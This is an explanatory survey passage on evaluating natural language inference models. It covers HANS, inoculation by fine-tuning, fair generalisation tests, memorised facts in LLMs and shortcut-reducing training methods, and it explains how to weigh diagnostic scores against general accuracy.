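Even a precise score does not show why a model succeeded or failed. If a model judges that "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators", there are at least four possible reasons for the error.

| Explanation | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't represent the distinction | DA has no information about word order | train it on many such pairs and see whether it still fails |
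| Its training never showed the distinction | MultiNLI has few non-entailments with complete word overlap | add some to the training data |
| The format is unfamiliar | a model with only pretraining gets a multiple-choice question | put solved examples in the prompt |
| The labels follow another standard | the key is strict, but the model answers like an ordinary reader | use related items on which the standards differ |

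An unfamiliar format can account for much of a low score. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested three large language models on a measure where guessing scores 50. With only a description of the task, PaLM scored 61.5, GPT-3.5 64.5 and LLaMA 56.6. Adding four examples with answers and explanations raised these scores to 80.2, 74.6 and 65.0. Four examples can't teach a model much vocabulary, so they probably helped mainly by showing what the task was.

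It is hard to tell whether a model fails because of its own limits or because of a gap in its training. McCoy and colleagues argued that BERT's failure on HANS came largely from its training data, MultiNLI, because another study had found the same version of BERT good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably had the information it needed but had not learned how it affects inference. This argument is indirect, but further training can test it.

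### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed taking a model trained on the original data, training it further on a few diagnostic items, and then testing it on unseen items from both the original and diagnostic sets.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The diagnostic score rises to about the level of the original score, which stays the same | the original training data lacked examples of this type |
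| Neither score changes much | the model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix |
| The original score falls | the two sets conflict, perhaps because they have different proportions of labels or because one has an artefact that the other lacks |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to ESIM and DA, both trained on MultiNLI, using up to 1,000 items from each of five stress tests by Naik and colleagues. The tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis gave the first result. With 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on these tests.

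The tests with misspelled words and long premises gave the second result. Even a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter hardly improved on misspellings. The result for long premises is weaker evidence about ESIM, because the model initially lost only 2.5 points on that test.

On the numerical test, ESIM caught up completely after 100 examples and DA after 750, but both lost substantial accuracy on MultiNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't need to, because three rules that check only for the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the 7,596 items correctly. If neither sentence contains one of these phrases, the label is always contradiction. Otherwise, the sentence containing the phrase usually indicates the label, since most neutral pairs are entailed pairs with the two sentences swapped.

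The first result needs similar caution because a model may learn only to skip one particular phrase, as Naik and colleagues' retraining suggested. MoNLI is a more convincing example because BERT also did well on nouns that were not in its added training data. The second result shows only that a model did not adapt to a limited number of examples under one training procedure. Inoculation is uninformative for the antonym test because every label is contradiction, so a model can succeed by always predicting that label.

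Later work found the same trade-off with a stronger model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculated RoBERTa with 100 to 300 examples on a version of NLI whose premises are tables. Accuracy rose on the altered items but fell on the original tests. In question answering, *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the risk that inoculation fits a model to artefacts of the challenge set. The misleading sentence always came last in the set that Liu and colleagues used for that task, so a model could learn to ignore the last sentence.

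### Retraining on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues added far more examples. They retrained all four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, an increase of about 8% in training data. The last column gives accuracy on lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent non-entailments, in that order.

| Model | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after | HANS non-entailments after |
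|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% | 26%, 74%, 100% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% | 90%, 100%, 100% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Accuracy on the HANS entailments stayed at 92% or higher. BERT and ESIM had scored far below chance on the non-entailments, so their improvement is strong evidence that the original failure came from the training data. DA's 26% reflects a limit of the model, which has no access to word order. But DA also scored 100% on the constituent non-entailments. A perfect score on this part of HANS doesn't require any grammar, because single words such as "unless", "or" and "probably" are enough to identify the label.

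McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments to find out whether the models had just memorised the templates. In each, they left six templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. In some cases, they left out both the entailed and the non-entailed version of a construction. The table shows BERT's results for six of these pairs.

| Omitted construction | Non-entailments | Entailments |
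|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrases, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 97% | 100% |
| relative clauses, as in "The actors that danced saw the author" | 84% | 100% |
| adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly" | 84% | 96% |
| clauses after verbs such as "said" and "remembered" | 98% | 43% |
| clauses directly after "unless" or "because" | 100% | 3% |
| main clauses in sentences with "unless" or "although" | 17% | 97% |

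In the first three rows, BERT did well on both labels, so what it learned from the added data carried over to new templates. The adverbs are the clearest case because none of the other templates contains them. BERT likely learned about "probably" and "certainly" during pretraining, and training on the added data made it less likely to ignore such words. The 100% for clauses after "unless" is much less impressive given the 3% for "because", since BERT was answering "non-entailment" to nearly every example with that structure.

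Transfer was worst for passives. When McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", BERT's accuracy on them fell from 100% before the retraining to 0%. The added data still included passives with the opposite label, and BERT may have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. When the only passives in the added data were entailed ones, accuracy on the non-entailed passives was also 0%.

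Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments among another group's comparative sentences, a construction that HANS lacks. Accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had therefore learned more than the 30 templates, but not a rule that worked regardless of length. McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs before it stops relying on a shortcut.

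### When a test of generalisation is fair

If the training data don't determine the right answer to a new item, a wrong answer is poor evidence of a fault in the model. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal definition of fair training data based on this idea. The definition uses a simple learner that receives each sentence as a tree and memorises, at every branching point, which output goes with each combination of inputs. Training data are fair if this learner can get the whole task right from them. One way to guarantee this is to include examples of every operation applied to every input it can take.

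Their small example uses the values true (T) and false (F), the operators "not" and "same" ("same" leaves a value unchanged), and "if … then", which gives F only for "if T then F". Each training item also shows the result of the inner step.

| Training item | After the inner step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| if T then same F | if T then F | F |
| if T then not F | if T then T | T |
| if F then not T | if F then F | T |
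| if F then same T | if F then T | T |

These four items show "not" and "same" with both T and F, and "if … then" with all four combinations. The learner can therefore solve "if T then not T", which it has never seen, by turning "not T" into F and looking up "if T then F". Without the third training item, the learner would have no way to learn what "not T" is, and the test would be unfair. Geiger and colleagues criticise two earlier tests of logical reasoning for this kind of gap, because both held back every example of some combination.

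Geiger and colleagues then built a fair but difficult NLI test with 500,000 training pairs. In one pair, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". Four standard types of network scored between 47% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. One of them got 98% of its training pairs right but only 53% of the test pairs. Two networks designed to combine the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase scored 80% and 90%. Because the researchers had built the training data to be sufficient for the task, they could attribute the standard networks' failure to the design of those networks. Three of the four compress each sentence separately before comparing the two.

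This standard is demanding because the training data must label every intermediate phrase. When Geiger and colleagues withheld those labels, all the models failed. MultiNLI has no such labels, so there is no comparable guarantee that HANS is fair, although its makers chose verbs that occur often enough in MultiNLI. The experiment used artificial words and no pretrained models, so its results can't be applied directly to BERT or to large language models. If a model's pretraining text is secret, nobody outside the company that built it can check whether a test is fair. Even an unfair test can reveal failures that users should expect, but those failures can't show that the model was unable to learn.

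### Success without the intended inference

High scores also have competing explanations. A model may have learned a template, as BERT did with passives, or its pretraining text may have included the test items or taught it that the hypothesis is true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this memorisation of facts from hypothesis-only artefacts. Both let a model answer without the premise, but a model picks up the artefacts from NLI data and the facts from pretraining.

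A model also may not use every clue available to it. Proebsting and Poliak cite evidence that NLI models take account of the premise even when they could score well without it. *UNMASK* tests whether a classifier uses a suspected clue by having a language model edit the clue out of a pair without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives the label associated with the clue a lower probability, it was probably using the clue. This happened for nine of ten clues with BERT and six with RoBERTa. One clue to contradiction, a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", had no detectable effect on either model despite its strong association with the label. But only 27 original pairs were available to test it, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

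McKenna and colleagues tested models' use of memorised facts on Levy/Holt, a set whose paired sentences mention the same two things and differ only in what they say about them. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand". They first gave each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. In a separate test, they replaced what the premise said about the two things with something random, pairing the premise "George Bush resided in Texas", for example, with the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Nearly all of these pairs should be non-entailments, though a manual check found that about 10% were entailments by accident.

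GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41% of the random pairs whose hypothesis it had labeled true, and for 19% of the others. LLaMA and PaLM were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they had labeled the hypothesis true. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates only slightly, to 39% and 18%.

A second control changed the names but kept the reasoning the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds if the names are replaced with Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the entailments with the original names, but only 76% with placeholders such as "location X", 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. The oddness of some of the new sentences may explain part of the drop, but it doesn't explain the errors on random premises.

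The next table compares pairs where the model's memory suggests the right label with pairs where it suggests the wrong one. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Model | Original names, memory right | Original names, memory wrong | Placeholders, memory right | Placeholders, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
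| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

The effect depends on the test. On pairs from the first RTE challenge, PaLM scored 87.1 when its memory was right and 83.4 when it was wrong. GPT-4 also did worse on the Levy/Holt pairs where memory was misleading, but McKenna and colleagues estimated its memory from the answers of the three older models. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The controls are still useful because makers of a new test set can include random premises and unfamiliar names. HANS largely avoids the problem by using unnamed senators and bankers.

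More recent work suggests that stored facts can still interfere with reasoning. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests models on questions that require them to set aside one known fact and still use another. For example, a question might ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it stood in Rome. The models often struggled, and simple fine-tuning did not always help. Models face a similar task when an NLI premise contradicts a well-known fact, although these questions are not an NLI test.

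McKenna and colleagues also found that models favoured "entailment" when the hypothesis used a more common expression than the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman studied this tendency further in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025). The tendency often leads to the right answer because general verbs tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, whispering to somebody entails talking to them, and "talk" is more common than "whisper". They fine-tuned four models on a collection of inferences and compared results on Levy/Holt pairs that fit the pattern with results on pairs that go against it.

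| Model | Fits the pattern, before and after | Goes against it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.0, 85.2 | 61.7, 62.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.5, 80.8 | 65.0, 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3, 83.6 | 57.2, 58.8 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 84.3, 85.3 | 70.6, 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement was on pairs that fit the pattern. Fine-tuning had improved three of the models mostly by making them rely more on the pattern as a useful guess, but an average over both groups would have made it look as if they had become much better at inference.

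### Training methods that reduce shortcuts

Developers can also try to remove shortcuts without training on the diagnostic templates. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, compares several such methods on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI. In a *product of experts*, a small model learns to predict labels from the suspected clues alone. Training combines its predictions with the main model's, so the main model gains little by relying on the same clues. A weighted version gives more weight to rare combinations of clue and label. Another method retrains the model on balanced groups, in which each clue is present as often as it is absent for every label. A simpler method gives extra weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong.

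The table gives mean accuracy on HANS over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap non-entailments | Subsequence non-entailments | Constituent non-entailments | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, balanced groups | 27.2 ± 18.1 | 6.2 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 1.7 | 56.8 ± 3.5 |
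| BERT, extra weight on errors | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 25.5 ± 3.6 | 34.0 ± 1.0 | 58.2 ± 2.1 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

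The weighted product of experts raised BERT's overall score by 12.6 points and lowered its score on the matched half of MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. But the results for lexical overlap varied so much between runs that three runs are too few to tell which of the two products of experts is better. Even with the better average, BERT scores far below chance on subsequence non-entailments. RoBERTa with ordinary training scores higher than every version of BERT in the table, so its different pretraining helped more than any of these methods.

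Some of BERT's gain may come from predicting "non-entailment" more often. Half of the examples in HANS are entailments, so the scores in the table imply that BERT's accuracy on those examples fell from about 99% to 93% with the weighted product of experts, and to 85% with extra weight on errors. These figures conflict with the paper's statement that nearly all the methods kept this accuracy above 97%.

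A higher diagnostic score is therefore not enough to show better inference. For product of experts and the methods based on balanced groups, *UNMASK* also measures how much the training reduced BERT's response to the clues. Retraining on balanced groups reduced that response by 62% and product of experts reduced it by 52%, yet product of experts gained more than twice as much on HANS. The 52% figure varied widely between runs, but the comparison does not suggest that the method that best suppresses the known clues will also do best on HANS.

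The gains on HANS did not carry over to other tasks either. When the researchers used the NLI models to classify film reviews and news articles without further training, the weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 0.2 points on reviews but lowered it by 5.8 on news, and it lowered RoBERTa's by 0.7 and 1.9. The news results varied by several points between runs, and classifying articles by topic is a poor test of grammar. A model gives stronger evidence of better inference when it improves on both labels of a construction that its training didn't target, as the retrained BERT did with "probably" and "certainly".

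## Weighing diagnostic results against general accuracy

A benchmark's overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the different kinds of item in it, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Suppose a model gets every item of one kind wrong, that kind makes up 2% of the benchmark, and the model gets 92% of the other items right. Its overall accuracy is 0.02 × 0% + 0.98 × 92% ≈ 90.2%. Raising its accuracy on the weak kind to 92% would add less than two points to the overall score.

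A diagnostic score also can't determine overall accuracy by itself, because it gives the model's accuracy on the difficult kind of item (a) but not how common that kind is in the text the model has to handle (s). The model in the example would be right 91.9% of the time if the difficult kind made up 0.1% of that text, but 64.4% of the time if it made up 30%. The proportions in the diagnostic set can't be used to estimate s, since its makers chose them. Half of the items in HANS are non-entailments whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, but such pairs make up only about 0.07% of MultiNLI's training data. A score of 10% on these items therefore doesn't mean that users should expect the model to be wrong 90% of the time, or even 1% of the time.

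### When the better model depends on the share

*UNMASK* reports results for two versions of BERT, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with a product of experts. They score 84.6% and 83.7% respectively on the matched half of MultiNLI, but 9.5% and 54.3% on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS. The table shows the overall accuracy each would have on mixtures of these two kinds of item.

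| Share of overlap non-entailments | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07%, as in MultiNLI | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| 1% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| 2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 5% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

If one model leads by g points on ordinary items and the other leads by d points on special items, the second is the better choice once the share of special items exceeds g / (g + d). For the two BERT models, that is 0.89 / (0.89 + 44.81), or about 1.9%. This threshold is uncertain because the product of experts gave very different HANS scores in different training runs. A score one standard deviation higher or lower would move the threshold to 1.4% or 3.3%. The calculation also assumes that special items in actual use are as hard as the ones in HANS, which may not be true of longer and more varied sentences.

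Some errors may also do more harm than others. If a mistake on a special item does c times as much damage as any other mistake, the threshold becomes g / (g + cd). With c = 10, the BERT trained with a product of experts is the better choice once special items reach a share of 0.2%.

The share has to be estimated, usually by reading a random sample of the inputs that the model will receive. A sample with no special items doesn't prove that there are none, but as a rule of thumb, if n random inputs contain none, the share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer choosing between the two BERT models would have to read about 155 inputs without finding an overlap non-entailment to be reasonably sure that the share was under 1.9%.

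### Large language models up to 2024

The wide gap between MultiNLI and HANS scores appeared in models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which could learn its shortcuts. Prompted models don't need that training, so their gap might be smaller. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six prompted models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. All six were base models, which are pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions. The test sets were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the likelier of two explanations for a pair of observations.

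Without solved examples in the prompt, every model did poorly on every test set except αNLI. A single example helped a great deal, which again suggests that a low score without examples often reflects an unfamiliar format. Adding more than three or four examples helped little further. With examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some sets, but none exceeded 70% on Adversarial NLI. The larger models still did far better on Adversarial NLI than a fine-tuned BERT.

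Madaan and colleagues also trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them during training. After 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the smaller model was no better than chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, while the larger one had improved on all three. BERT, by contrast, did well on MultiNLI while failing half of HANS.

High scores could also come from test items appearing in the pretraining text. The researchers searched the pretraining text of their own two models for eight-token sequences from the test items. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped, probably because their premises come from public sources, but accuracy was practically the same with and without the overlapping items. HANS had almost no overlap. Nearly every Adversarial NLI item had some, which left too few clean items for a useful comparison. These results suggest that overlap did little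 to raise the two models' scores on SNLI and MultiNLI, but other developers use different pretraining text, and a search for exact sequences misses reworded copies.

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had got wrong and found that every label was open to some interpretation. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The MultiNLI label is neutral, but the model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people who judged it for ChaosNLI. The three examples they print are all in ChaosNLI, whose makers picked pairs with split votes. If the other errors came from there too, it isn't surprising that they were ambiguous.

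On the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, replacing the original labels with the majority label from the 100 votes raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 57.7% to 67.5%. When many of a model's remaining errors are disputes about labels, another point of general accuracy may mean only that the model agrees more often with a particular group of annotators. A diagnostic set whose labels follow from grammar is more useful at that stage, unless the model has already solved it.

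### Results from 2025 and 2026

Developers had mostly stopped reporting NLI scores for new language models by 2024, and no HANS or Adversarial NLI scores appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026. The most useful later results on these sets are in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025), which tested five models with two prompts. The plain prompt contains eight solved examples. The longer prompt's examples also explain why each possible label might be correct, so that the model argues for every label before choosing one. Each cell gives the score with the plain prompt, then the score with explanations. The last column is for the third round of Adversarial NLI.

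| Model | SNLI | HANS | Stress tests | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0%, 90.3% | 88.1%, 88.9% | 78.3%, 82.4% | 61.6%, 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8%, 82.7% | 86.9%, 88.4% | 84.3%, 85.6% | 64.1%, 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2%, 84.0% | 73.1%, 85.4% | 80.5%, 82.5% | 59.5%, 67.4% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.5%, 80.5% | 81.0%, 84.5% | 74.3%, 80.2% | 61.3%, 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 59.6%, 66.1% | 74.7%, 81.7% | 66.0%, 68.1% | 49.9%, 49.7% |

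With the plain prompt, GPT-4o was only three points less accurate on HANS than on SNLI, while BERT in 2019 was about 30 points less accurate on HANS than on MultiNLI. The shortcut that made HANS famous therefore no longer describes the behavior of a model like GPT-4o well. GPT-4o's 88% on HANS could still hide a weakness, since a model that got all the entailments right and 76% of the non-entailments would have the same score. Newer models would probably do better still, but that is a guess based on their general progress.

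Gemini 2.0 Flash and Phi-4 also switch places in the table, as the two BERT models do. With the plain prompt, Gemini beats Phi-4 by 1.7 points on SNLI but loses by 7.9 on HANS, so Phi-4 would be the better choice if more than about 18% of inputs resembled HANS and the rest resembled SNLI. With explanations, Gemini is ahead on both. The ranking depended on the prompt at least as much as on the models, and the SNLI difference is small compared with the variation between sets of examples.

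Adversarial NLI is still much harder than HANS for these models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, November 2026) reports the newest scores on the third round of Adversarial NLI, for six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families. The best macro-F1, the F-measure averaged over the three labels, was 66.8, from Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and 24 examples. The same model scored 60.0 without examples. The three smallest models scored between 50 and 53. These results somewhat overstate typical performance because they are the best of many combinations of example length and number. Even so, all six models did better than the fine-tuned models of 2019.

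Some of the remaining errors may be due to problems with the labels. In one case that Honda and Oka examined, GPT-4o concluded that a film was not in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. That inference seems sensible, but it didn't match the gold label. In other cases the model used facts about a director that the premise doesn't give. Nobody has measured what a careful reader would score if the disputed labels were removed, so it's hard to say how far a score in the high sixties is from the best achievable score.

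Small models can still fail HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 with one billion parameters scored 52.3%, close to what guessing would give. The researchers raised the score to 54.9% by strengthening some parts of the network that help it connect a word such as "who" to its place in a clause. Answers to HANS items from the same template tend to change together, so a gain of under three points is not strong evidence that the model got better at grammar.

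General and diagnostic scores can also differ sharply on the SuperGLUE diagnostic set. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) compares several models on this set with Vega v2, the top system on the RTE leaderboard. Vega v2 got 43.3% of the diagnostic items right, while always answering "non-entailment" would have scored 58.3%. Its scores for the two labels imply that it answered "entailment" to about nine pairs in ten. The cause might be a shortcut or a fault in how its developers prepared the predictions, but these figures don't show which. Phi-3 Medium, a model much less known for its RTE results, scored 87.5% on RTE pairs and 76.8% on the diagnostic set, where people had scored 88%.

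Strong models already score near the top on some newer diagnostic sets. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tests whether models can tell valid arguments from invalid ones, regardless of whether the conclusion is believable. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a believable conclusion but is invalid. Of the 14 models tested, six, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 95% on validity. When the same answers were scored against believability instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 47 points lower, close to chance. This lower score is a sign of success because the model should ignore believability when judging validity, and it did.

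*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) has the opposite problem. It tests 188 pairs about verbs of causing. A speaker who says that Larry "caused the car to stop", rather than "stopped the car", suggests that he did it in an unusual way. DeBERTa and BART got none of the pairs right, and RoBERTa got five. But every gold label is entailment or contradiction, based on what the speaker suggests, and the models nearly always answered "neutral", which is defensible under the strict standard. The 0% scores, reported in September 2026, are therefore compatible with reasonable answers. All three models also date from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show how newer models would perform.

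### Old failures and current models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, criticises the habit of treating poor diagnostic results as limits of the whole technology, which he calls "underclaiming". He gives the example of a 2017 experiment in which added sentences misled question-answering systems and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a version of XLNet scored 89 on the original questions and 69 on the altered ones, making about half as many errors on the altered questions as the best 2017 system. Researchers, including Linzen in 2020, still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

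The delay is partly unavoidable because careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019 and five studied only BERT. The delay matters when newer models behave differently. On SuperGLUE's test of using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. Even so, most methods for analysing BERT work on DeBERTa with little change.

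In a June 2026 article, Lappin concluded that language models do well on NLI data like their training data but get worse quickly on other data, which suggests pattern recognition more than reasoning. The article's evidence on NLI comes from two studies of BERT, from 2019 and 2021, and a 2024 study of sentence pairs from computer science papers. In the 2024 study, RoBERTa's score fell by only about 2% when the test pairs came from a different subfield. Llama 2 scored far below both RoBERTa and human readers, but it is several generations old. Lappin's conclusion could be right about some current models, and the article's sections on other tasks do use newer ones, but these NLI results are poor support for it.

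Bowman separately objects that absolute scores on adversarially collected sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model answers 95% of a large pool of questions correctly, it will score 0% on a test that contains only the 5% it missed. The same procedure would also give 0% for a model that is right 60% of the time. Similar models will do badly on the same items whatever their ability, and even a careful human reader could score 0% on a set of pairs where that reader disagrees with the majority. Bowman leaves open whether such sets are good for comparing models.

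In an earlier paper, from 2021, Bowman and George Dahl set out four requirements for a general benchmark. Good scores should reflect real ability at the task, the labels should be dependable, the test set should be large enough to detect small differences between models, and the benchmark should discourage harmful social biases. Collecting items that a model gets wrong doesn't guarantee any of these. It may also exclude phenomena that the task requires but the model already handles, which would give a distorted picture of the task.

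This argument is strong against reading Adversarial NLI as a measure of how much language a model understands. It is much weaker against HANS or MoNLI, whose makers generated every item from a rule without first checking whether a model failed it. A model that can do the inference can score 100% on them. Their scores are meaningful in absolute terms for the constructions they cover, but don't show how often those constructions occur.

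Another argument for targeted tests is that general scores often fail to separate models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make this argument using math tests. On MATH 500, a general collection of problems, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of their own tests, which requires writing a formal proof, the same models score 35%, 94% and 49%. They think a test is still useful when two or three models get nearly everything right, as long as it separates the rest. By that standard, HANS remains useful for small models even if the strongest ones have solved it.

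However, success on a targeted test doesn't guarantee success on ordinary text. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examines this for coreference, the task of deciding which expressions refer to the same thing. Researchers often assume that a challenge set is at least as hard as the task it comes from, so a system that solves the set should also handle the task. One chapter tests this assumption by comparing sentences written to be difficult, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", with pronouns in text that people wrote for other purposes. It draws on an earlier paper, "Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task", which found that prompted language models did well on the difficult sentences but relatively poorly on some of the ordinary pronouns.

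Porada also found that coreference benchmarks rank the same models differently, partly because their makers define coreference in different ways. This is a good reason to report results on both challenge sets and attested text, and to explain any disagreement between them, which an average would hide. The thesis isn't about NLI, but NLI results could disagree in the same way. A model could label every HANS pair about senators and bankers correctly and still mislabel a pair containing a long sentence from a contract.

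### What each score can settle

A researcher who wants to know whether a model relies on word overlap needs a diagnostic set, because models that follow different rules can have the same general accuracy. The general score is still useful in that research for measuring how much a remedy lowers overall accuracy. The product of experts lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by less than a point. Claims about current models require testing current models, preferably alongside an older one on the same items so that readers can see what has changed.

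General accuracy is more useful than diagnostic results for following a large model's progress during training, but it is much less reliable for a smaller model. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose, on a scale where 1 means that every later version of a model beats every earlier one. The figures for their larger model were 0.77 on MultiNLI and 0.57 on HANS. For the smaller model they were 0.34 and 0.32, so neither set would reliably show which of two nearby versions was better.

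A developer choosing a model and a prompt can combine the two kinds of score after estimating what share of the inputs resemble the diagnostic set. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the prompt with explanations lowered the score on SNLI by 3.2 points and raised it on HANS by 12.4, so it improves the combined score if more than about a fifth of the inputs resemble HANS. It also produces much longer answers, so it costs more to run. The best evidence is a labeled sample of the developer's own inputs, large enough to include the rare kinds that matter. Public benchmarks can help the developer decide which models to test on that sample.

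Users seldom have such a sample, and they can't determine from either kind of score whether a particular answer is right. A general accuracy of 90% is an average over other people's sentences, but a diagnostic result can at least help users choose which answers to check. If a model often mishandles "unless", a person using it to read contracts should reread every clause that contains the word. Bowman warns that researchers lose this influence over users when they exaggerate a system's failures. People who see a system work well every day have little reason to believe that it understands nothing, and may then ignore a specific warning that is true.
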